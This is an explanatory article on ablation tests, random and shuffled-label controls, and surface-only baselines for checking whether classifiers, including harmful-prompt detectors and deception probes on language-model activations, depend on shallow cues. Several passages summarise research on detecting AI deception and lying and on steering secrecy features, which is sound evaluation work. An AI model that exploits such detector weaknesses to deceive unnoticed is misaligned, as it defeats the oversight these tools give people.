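# Using ablation to test whether a classifier relies on a few shallow cues

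## Shortcuts, and why test accuracy does not reveal them

An ablation test removes something that performance may depend on and measures how much performance drops. Researchers use such tests to find out whether a text classifier, such as one that flags harmful prompts, detects harm or only a few telltale words. One of the best-documented early examples involves Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to add, read and name musical notes for German audiences in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. An official commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans also answered people other than his owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten.

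In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes removing the horse's possible sources of help one at a time. He first removed the questioner's knowledge by showing Hans number cards that nobody present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the card. Pfungst then tested the role of sight by having Hans wear large blinders while the questioner stood either in or out of view. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view, but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was hidden. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

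The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the count reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movement on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20.

An earlier attempt had nearly given the opposite answer. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked past them. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see anyone. If an ablation removes a cue only in part, the cue can easily seem not to matter.

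A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful and benign prompts. It usually learns from examples that carry the right answer, called the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the property the classifier should detect, like the head jerk that predicted the right number of taps. A surface cue is a shortcut visible in the form of the text, such as a word, the text's length, its punctuation, or a template. Other shortcuts are less visible. For instance, whether a passage is role-play may predict its label, even though no particular word marks it as role-play.

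### A test set from the same source

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Every harmful prompt happens to begin with "How to", and no benign one does.

| | Begins "How to" | Begins otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 0 |
| Benign | 0 | 500 |

The developer trains a classifier on 800 of these prompts and keeps 200, chosen at random, for testing. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: flag prompts that are harmful, and flag prompts that begin with "How to". They give different results only for prompts in the two empty cells. A random split leaves those cells empty in the test set too, so both rules score 100%. They would also score 100% on a test set ten times as large if it came from the same source.

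Users will soon send prompts with the combinations of opening and content missing from the dataset. The second rule flags "How to bake bread" and misses "Explain the steps for building a bomb". The developer could have discovered this beforehand by deleting "How to" from the test prompts. The first rule would still score 100%, while the second would call everything benign and score about 50%. Another way is to keep the opening and change the content. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread" to see whether detectors still flagged it.

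The problem is harder to spot in real datasets, which are messier. If 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones began "How to", the second rule would be 95% accurate, and the developer might well mistake it for a good detector that still gets a few hard cases wrong.

### The account of shortcut learning

Researchers had described this failure under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered the cases into one account. In that paper, a "shortcut" is a whole decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper sorts decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also fit new data from the same source, and only some of those keep working when the data change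 in a systematic way. An ordinary test set checks only the first two of these conditions.

In a toy example from "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks", a small network was trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and the network learned position instead. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the shapes moved.

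A less artificial example they cite is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and could guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the opportunities for them in a dataset and to the way training settles on one rule among those that fit. They cite evidence that the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights a little after each batch of examples, tends to find simple functions. With the usual measure of error, learning also tends to stop once a simple predictor works.

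Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly networks can favour simple cues. They built artificial inputs out of separate coordinates, each sufficient to predict the label. A single cut-off separates the classes in the simple coordinate, but the complex ones require several because the classes alternate in bands. Networks trained on one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones used only the simple one. Shuffling its values across examples lowered the score (the area under the precision–recall curve) from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing, while shuffling all 249 others had no effect. In a further experiment, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still relied on the simple one, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%.

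Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate before training, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Scrambling the simple coordinate after training gives the opposite result, because that ablation tests which cues a particular network uses, while removing a cue before training tests what a network could learn from the rest of the data.

Shah and colleagues used synthetic data and offered the wider application as a conjecture. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, describes separate work in which networks learned differences between class averages first, then correlations between inputs, and finer statistics only later. It cautions that this order may arise because networks learn frequent patterns first and simple patterns happen to be the frequent ones.

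A later result puts a limit on the preference for simple cues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for every training example because its predictions are imperfect. With N examples the total is L + N × D. The intended rule usually has the larger L, so the shortcut wins while N is small. If the intended rule also has the smaller D, it becomes the cheaper one once

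N > (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended).

If a more reliable cue takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simpler one but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the switch to it comes at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested this idea by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in coloured images. With few images, the networks relied on colour, a simple but unreliable cue. With more, they switched to the digit's shape. Across all the variants tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

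The preference is real but depends on the amount of data, and more data helps only when the intended property predicts the label better than the shortcut does. In another version of the task, each image carried a small watermark that was hard to learn but predicted the label better than shape did. With enough data, the networks shifted from shape towards the watermark. In the "How to" dataset, the shortcut is both simple and perfectly predictive, so its D is zero and adding more such data would not favour the intended rule.

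Larger models also learn shortcuts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data, and found that every size had learned accidental correlations from it. One such correlation led the models to omit the usual opening line of an answer when the request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), seven models that answer questions about videos learned during fine-tuning to answer many of them from the text alone. Fine-tuning increased the number of questions each model could answer this way by at least a fifth of the test set, and the shortcut formed at every amount of training data tested.

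### What a detector reads

Some detectors of harm or deception take text as input, while others take a language model's activations as it processes the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it transforms its input layer by layer. The activations at one layer and one position in the text form a long list, h.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations while the model stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score, s = w·h + b. It flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

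Each list of activations is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The weights w of a linear probe define a direction, which is a line in that space. The probe's score depends only on a point's position along this line, so moving the point at right angles to the line does not change the score.

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of malicious-prompt detectors, used an SAE with 131,072 features.

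Researchers often evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still make many errors at the threshold its operators choose.

### Why detectors of harm and deception are exposed

Harmful and harmless examples often come from different sources. Fomin's benchmark combines 18 public datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier can label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held whole datasets out of training. Harmful prompts within a dataset also tend to share phrasing and vocabulary.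 Probes that scored above 98% on familiar data did far worse on unfamiliar data, which Wang and colleagues attribute to such patterns.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chatbots have tended not to deceive by default, so researchers commonly place them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. A detector trained on the resulting examples may learn to detect the fictional setting instead of deception. Smith and colleagues also doubt that such role-play counts as deception, so the labels may be wrong.

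In lie-detection data, the model often lies because it was told to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that several earlier lie-detection probes were trained on data in which the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) tells the model to be honest or to deceive. In some of these datasets, that instruction is the only difference between the two classes. A probe can then score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the model goes on to say. The "How to" dataset has the same problem, except that its cue is in the prompt rather than the instructions.

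Finding one such cue does not show how many there are. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular fake-news dataset whose real articles all come from a single newswire and whose fake ones come from other outlets. The newswire's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Yet when Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, the F1 score (which balances missed positives against false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926. House style runs through the entire text, so the dataset contained many shallow cues. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same classifiers ranked true and false claims at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Those claims are also much shorter than news articles, which may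 account for part of the drop.

A cue's presence in the data also does not prove that a classifier uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the word "never" and several other surface patterns correlate with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote sentence pairs to remove one pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the prediction changed. Of ten candidate patterns, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six, though both had learned from the same examples. On a sentiment task, the procedure found surface patterns that correlated with the label, but the classifier relied on none of them.

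## How an ablation curve is drawn and read

An ablation curve plots a classifier's performance against the number of cues removed, usually with the most important removed first. It shows how many cues the classifier can lose before it fails. Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, which can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but not how many it could lose.

The method comes from research on explaining image classifiers. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, trace it to work from 2016 and 2018 in which researchers overwrote the most important parts of a picture first and tracked how the classifier's output changed. In their example, a network classifies an image as an albatross with high confidence. They black out pixels from most to least important and get an area under the curve of 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of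 the pixels must be blacked out before the network stops classifying the image as an albatross. Removal is also a common way to explain models in general, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 existing methods all work by simulating the removal of features.

### Drawing the curve

The auditor first chooses a unit to remove. For a detector that reads text, the unit might be a word or a passage. For a probe, it might be a direction in activation space or a single SAE feature.

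The next step is to rank the units by importance. In a linear classifier, the size of each unit's weight is a reasonable guide. Another option is to remove each unit alone and measure how much performance drops, but this fails when units can substitute for each other. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy model that adds 0.7 to its score if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. When all four are present, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so all four look useless. A detector that flags prompts containing "bomb" or "explosive" would have the same problem with prompts that contain both.

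The ranking should come from examples that the auditor won't use for scoring. Otherwise some units will rank high because they happened to help on those examples, and removing them will exaggerate the drop. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping". *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites a severe case, in which researchers selected features using all the data and then got perfect classification on entirely fake datasets. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes how to avoid the error by splitting the data into ten parts, ranking the genes on nine of them, scoring on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been used for scoring.

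The auditor then removes the top k units, scores the classifier, raises k and repeats. The auditor can keep the original ranking throughout or rank the remaining units again after each removal. *Genome-Wide Expression Profiling Reveals S100B as Biomarker for Invasive Aspergillosis* kept the original ranking and discarded genes 10% at a time, starting with the least useful. Ranking again takes more work but makes a large difference when units overlap.

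Let A(k) be the performance with the top k units removed, so that A(0) is the performance of the intact classifier. Two numbers summarise the curve. One is the area under it, divided here by the total number of units so that it equals the curve's average height. The other is the half-point, the smallest k at which half the margin over chance is gone:

A(k) ≤ c + (A(0) − c) / 2,

where c is the score from guessing.

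### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and that a detector reads ten numerical cues. Cue i averages m_i on harmful prompts and −m_i on harmless ones. Around those averages it varies with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the other cues. The best linear detector weights each cue by its m_i, and its accuracy is

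Φ(√(m_1² + m_2² + … + m_10²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This is a special case of a result set out by Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*. The lowest possible error is Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the two class averages relative to the noise.

Detector A has one strong cue with m = 2.0 and nine weak ones with m = 0.3. The squares add up to 4 + 9 × 0.09 = 4.81, whose square root is 2.19, so its accuracy is 98.6%. Detector B has ten equal cues with m = 0.694 and is also 98.6% accurate on an ordinary test, but its ablation curve differs from A's.

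| Cues removed | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| 9 | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The average height is 0.74 for detector A and 0.90 for detector B. Detector A reaches its half-point at six cues and detector B at ten. Detector A's dominant cue supplies 83% of the sum of squares, but losing it removes only 17 of the 49 points above chance, because accuracy has little room to rise near 100%. The steep first step is therefore a much better sign of the dominant cue than the half-point is.

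The area also depends on the length of the list. If the auditor added 90 useless cues to the end of both lists, the two curves would stay at 50% for most of their length, and their average heights would fall to 0.52 and 0.54.

Edin and colleagues warn against comparing such areas between models for another reason. Two of their toy models are linear, each with four correctly ranked features. The average drop is 0.75 for one and 0.90 for the other, only because the second puts most of its weight on a single feature. They consider this a flaw because they want to judge the ranking. An auditor can use the difference to see how heavily a detector relies on a few cues, but a bad ranking could mislead them. If the auditor removed detector A's weak cues first, the detector would still be 97.7% accurate after nine removals and would look even more robust than detector B.

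### What to put in place of a removed cue

A trained classifier usually needs a value for every cue, so the auditor removes a cue by replacing its value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes three common replacements: zero, the cue's mean, and the cue's value from another randomly chosen example. All three remove the cue's information about the current input, but they can give very different results.

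Detector A is 81.6% accurate when its strong cue is set to the mean over all prompts, but only 52.9% accurate when the cue's value is taken from another prompt. Half of the values taken from other prompts come from the opposite class, and these usually outweigh the nine weak cues, even though the weak cues are as informative as before.

Zero is a safe replacement value here because it is the mean. But suppose the strong cue averaged 7 for harmful prompts and 3 for harmless ones. Compared with setting the cue to its mean, setting it to zero would lower every score by the same large amount. The detector would then call almost every prompt harmless, and its accuracy would be 50%. The AUROC would still be 0.90, as it is with the mean, because shifting every score equally does not change their order.

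Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by a misleading replacement "spoofing". To separate the two, they tested the language model GPT-2-small on completing sentences with the right name. For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the component's output. For the median component, this minimum damage was 11% of the damage from replacing the output with zeros, 33% of the damage from using the mean, and 18% of the damage from using values from other examples. Most of the measured drop therefore came from the replacement values rather than the missing information.

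The opposite error is to leave part of the cue in place, as von Osten's small blinders did. Hama and colleagues note that blurring pixels may understate their importance if the network recognises blurred pictures well.

### Frozen and refit curves

To draw a frozen curve, the auditor changes only the inputs to the trained detector. A refit curve requires training a new detector after each removal, on data that lack the same cues. ROAR (remove and retrain) is a well-known version of this second approach.

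Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the corresponding quantities "model reliance" and "algorithm reliance". Model reliance is the error after swapping a cue's values between examples, divided by the ordinary error. For the strong cue in detector A it is 47.1% divided by 1.4%, or about 33, and for a weak cue it is about 1.1. Algorithm reliance compares a model trained with the cue to another trained without it. Fisher and colleagues point out that this comparison involves two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the cue.

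In the ten-cue example, the frozen and refit curves are identical if the auditor replaces cues with their means. The cues are independent, so removing one doesn't change the best weights for the others.

Suppose detector A has an eleventh cue that is an exact copy of its strongest one, and the detector ignores the copy. When the auditor removes the original, the frozen detector falls to 81.6% as before, but a refit detector switches to the copy and stays at 98.6%. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures how this detector performs without the original cue, while the second measures how well a detector can perform when refit on the remaining cues.

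The copy also shows why re-ranking matters. Detector A gives the copy no weight, so a fixed ranking by weight puts it last, and the refit curve stays at or above 97.7% until only the copy is left. If the auditor re-ranks the cues after the first refit, the copy comes next, and removing it lowers the refit curve to 81.6% at k = 2.

Such duplication occurs in trained networks too. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on tasks such as tracking bracket nesting depth, then removed the direction in their activations that a linear probe used. A newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one network, both the original and new probes had an accuracy of 1.000.

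Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, drew refit curves with a new ranking after each removal. On simulated data with 20 features, the F1 score stayed at 0.7899 after the two top-ranked features were removed, then fell to 0.7539 after the third removal. A score that is unchanged to four decimal places suggests that other features carried exactly the same information. Salih trained and tested on the same data, so these scores measure the model's fit to that data, not its performance on new cases.

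| Frozen curve | Refit curve | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls fast | Falls fast | The detector relies on a few units, and the data contain no good substitute |
| Falls fast | Stays high | The detector relies on a few units, but a new one could do well without them |
| Falls slowly | Falls slowly | The detector spreads its reliance over many units, and no small set is indispensable |
| Falls slowly | Falls fast | Something is probably wrong with the test |

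Refitting could always reproduce the frozen detector, so the refit detector should not do much worse than the frozen one when the auditor removes the same units. If it does, the training may have failed or had too few examples, or the auditor may have ranked the units differently for the two curves.

A refit curve may stay high because the detector has learned the property it should have used all along, as when Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate and their networks learned the complex ones. It may also stay high because the detector has found more shortcuts, so a high curve isn't necessarily good news.

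Which curve matters more depends on what the auditor wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction for explanations. Applicants judged by a model want to know why that model reached its decision, while a scientist may use a model only to discover relationships in the data. An auditor about to deploy a detector is closer to the applicant and needs the frozen curve, while one deciding whether a dataset is fit for training detectors needs the refit curve.

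### Few cues and shallow cues

Detector B's accuracy falls slowly, which rules out reliance on one or two of its cues, but all ten could still be shallow. They might be the prompt's length, its punctuation, its use of capitals, its opening verb and six other matters of style. The detector would still be 98.6% accurate on this data, and 94.0% after losing five cues, but it could fail on harmful prompts written in a different style. Verma's fake-news classifier was a real example, since it could fall back on the newswire's house style.

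A fast fall does not show that a cue is shallow. A detector might depend on one SAE feature that activates when someone asks for help hurting another person, which is close to what it should detect. Its curve could look exactly like that of a detector that depends on the words "How to". To tell whether cues are shallow, the auditor has to look at what they are and test the detector on prompts that contain the cue but no harm, and on prompts that contain the harm but not the cue.

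Even the number of cues depends on the unit removed. Detector B uses ten cues but combines them into one weighted sum, which is a single direction in the space of cues. If the auditor removes that direction, accuracy falls to 50% in one step. The same happens to every frozen linear probe when its own direction is removed, even though the probe may draw on hundreds of different words.

Copies can distort the count the other way. Suppose detector A had divided the weight of its strong cue equally between the original and the copy. Removing either one would leave an accuracy of 98.2%, because the other would still provide the cue. With enough near-copies, the curve would fall slowly even for a detector that relies on a single underlying cue. Removing closely correlated units as a group helps with this problem.

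### Controls

Removing any units may hurt performance, so the auditor also needs a random control, which removes the same number of units chosen at random. For detector A, removing one random cue leaves 96.8% on average, while removing the top-ranked cue leaves 81.6%. For detector B, the two figures are the same because all its cues are equally important.

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained a probe on SAE features to identify which of 174 actions a video showed, then set features to zero without retraining the probe. Zeroing the ten most heavily weighted features cut its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random ones left it at 20.4%. The curve did not keep falling, and accuracy was back up to 16.1% with the top 100 features zeroed. Removing many features can lower accuracy whichever ones are chosen.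 With another type of SAE, zeroing the top 500 features lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%, but zeroing 500 random features also lowered it to 14.9%.

Randomly chosen words used for comparison should be about as frequent as the words they are compared with, not just equal in number. Ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary will mostly be rare, so ablating them will barely change the prompts. Jiang similarly compared the probe's direction with random directions along which the activations varied about as much.

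One random draw is also too few, because the auditor needs to know how much the control varies. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used random labels and random directions as controls and expressed results relative to each control's spread. The two controls differed more in spread than in average.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, compared chosen features with many random groups, although they changed the strength of features in a running model instead of removing them. Turning down two features related to secrecy made the model reveal a secret word in 100% of the cases where it had withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs drawn from eight other deception-related features. They report p < 0.001 from 28 such pairs. Ranking above all 28 could not alone give a p-value below about 0.03, so the reported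 value must depend on an assumption about how the control results are distributed.

Refit curves also need a control with shuffled labels, because a flexible classifier can score well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

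Shuffling labels within groups can isolate a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined probes that predict success from a model's internal states. A probe might predict success using only a state's position in the text, since some positions have higher success rates than others. As a control, the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between the states and the labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

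The same control could work for Fomin's benchmark of malicious prompts. An auditor would shuffle the labels within each of the 18 source datasets and retrain the classifier. Any score above chance would then come from recognising the source. Shuffling would not change the labels in the eleven datasets that contain only one kind of prompt.

The auditor should train several detectors from different random seeds because, as Fisher and colleagues emphasise, models with nearly equal accuracy can rely on entirely different cues. If the data contain a strong cue and its exact copy, one detector may rely on the original and another on the copy. Removing the original would then leave the first detector at 81.6% and the second at 98.6%. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model,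 stay the same across retraining and put every feature in order all at once. For two interchangeable features, the order flips between seeds up to half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models brought the rate of flips below 1%, but meant reporting ties between interchangeable features.

### Ablating the detector or the running model

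All tests on detectors A and B change only the detector's input. For a probe, this means editing the copy of the activations that goes to the probe while the language model continues with the originals, so the result concerns only the probe.

In a different experiment, the researcher edits the activations while the model is running, so that later layers compute with the edited values, and then measures the model's output. This tests what information the model uses, which may differ from what the probe uses. A deception probe could depend on a trace of role-play that has no effect on the model's answer, and the model could use information that the probe does not use.

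Jiang's experiments show that the second kind of test can easily mislead. In a network that tracked brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. Because the information remained, neither this drop nor a drop near zero could show whether the network needed it. Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing equally large random sets of directions reduced it by less than 3%.

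Replacement values must also be chosen more carefully in a running model than in a linear probe. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that replacing even an irrelevant component's output with zeros can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, which disrupts parts that do matter. Replacing the output with its mean is less likely to do this. A linear probe has no later layers, and the choice of constant only shifts all its scores by the same amount.

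## How well a classifier does on surface features alone

Before ablating anything, an auditor can train a second classifier on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and a few common words, and compare its score with the detector's. This surface-only baseline is the check that takes the least work, because it needs only the labelled examples. It resembles the end of a refit curve, where the auditor has removed everything except the surface features and retrained.

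Suppose a detector of harmful prompts has an AUROC of 0.95. If a baseline that uses only surface features reaches 0.93 on the same test set, the detector's score is weak evidence that it recognises harm. If the baseline reaches only 0.60, the detector must be using something the baseline missed, although that could be another shortcut.

The check became well known through natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. The label is meant to depend on both sentences, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% right, compared with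 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers had often used the same patterns, such as contradicting a premise by adding "no" or by claiming that someone was sleeping. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that hypothesis-only classifiers clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Hypotheses written by language models seem to contain the same patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a test set written by GPT-4.

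Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples their baseline classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), then tested three leading models that saw both sentences. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons.

### An audit of TruthfulQA

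TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its current two-choice version pairs each question with one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could pick out the true answers without seeing the questions or knowing any facts.

They described each of the 1,580 answers by six numbers:

- how many negation words it contains
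- whether it opens with a negation
- its rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of those words
- the share of its words that are distinct

They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, using five-fold cross-validation, which scores each fifth of the data with a classifier trained on the rest. They put both answers to each question in the same fifth, so the classifier was never tested on an answer whose partner it had trained on. The classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715.

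As a control, Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within each pair and repeated the audit. The swapped data gave an average AUROC of 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, and none of the 10,000 swaps reached 0.715.

They also removed features and retrained the classifier, which gives a few points on a refit curve.

| Features removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.715 |
| Opening negation | 0.714 |
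| Negation count | 0.641 |
| Both negation features | 0.592 |
| Hedging rate | 0.707 |
| All three length and vocabulary features | 0.674 |

Removing the opening-negation feature alone changes almost nothing, because the negation count carries the same information. Removing both lowers the score by 0.12, more than the sum of the two separate drops. The resulting score of 0.592 is still well above the score with swapped labels (0.498, with a standard deviation of 0.014), so negation is the largest cue but not the only one.

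The classifier relies mostly on three words. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and 0. This pattern is partly legitimate, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, negation should not be such a strong clue to whether an answer is true.

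The same six features did even better on HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting answers that a language model has made up. They reached an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones average 2.3. Without the length and vocabulary features, the AUROC fell to 0.544.

### Removing examples instead of features

Once a baseline has exposed a shortcut, the dataset's owner can try to remove it by discarding examples. A well-known method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed. It works in rounds:

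1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data, use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers, and set the sample aside.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly when they had not trained on it.
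4. Discard the highest-scoring examples and return to step 2, until the dataset reaches a chosen size or too few examples score above a set threshold.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI's training data from 550,000 examples to 182,000. A strong model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering, while people still did well.

That drop means something different from a drop on an ablation curve. Ablation keeps every example but removes a feature the classifier could use. AFLite removes whole examples, which leaves the remaining texts intact but changes how often the cue and the label occur together. It also discards the examples that are easiest to predict, whether a shortcut or the property itself makes them easy. Gururangan and colleagues point out that easy examples can involve real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal.

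Discarding the prompts that a cue classifies correctly can also reverse the cue. In the messier version of the "How to" dataset, 475 of the 500 harmful prompts and 25 of the 500 benign ones begin with "How to". If the developer discards every prompt that the opening classifies correctly, 25 harmful prompts without "How to" and 25 benign prompts with it remain, so the opening still predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this problem for SNLI, where discarding every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Keeping 25 prompts for each combination of label and opening would balance the data but discard 900 of the 1,000 prompts. In the original version, two of the four combinations are empty, so the data can't be balanced this way. Deleting the words "How to" would remove that cue from either version without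 losing any prompts.

Filtering in rounds helps because the classifiers retrain as the cue weakens. Namjoo and colleagues used a similar procedure on TruthfulQA to target their six features. They repeatedly discarded the pair whose style difference most reinforced the overall pattern, refitted the classifier, and afterwards restored any pair that did no harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and an AUROC of 0.528. When they ranked the pairs only once, at the start, the lowest AUROC they reached was 0.583. With the same number of pairs kept, AFLite left an AUROC of 0.603 on the six features, and random removal left 0.715. AFLite did worse on this measure because it targets anything predictable, not just those six features.

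### Whether the detector uses the cues

A strong surface baseline shows that the data permit a shortcut, but not that a given detector uses it, because the baseline is a different model. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis got 70% right, and one given both sentences got 91%. The hypothesis-only model therefore achieved more than half of the full model's improvement over guessing.

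Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had classified correctly and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label. The full model gave the new one in about 73% of the 300 SNLI cases. It did worst, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to "follows from the premise". So the model mostly used the premise, although it could have gotten many answers in the original data right without it.

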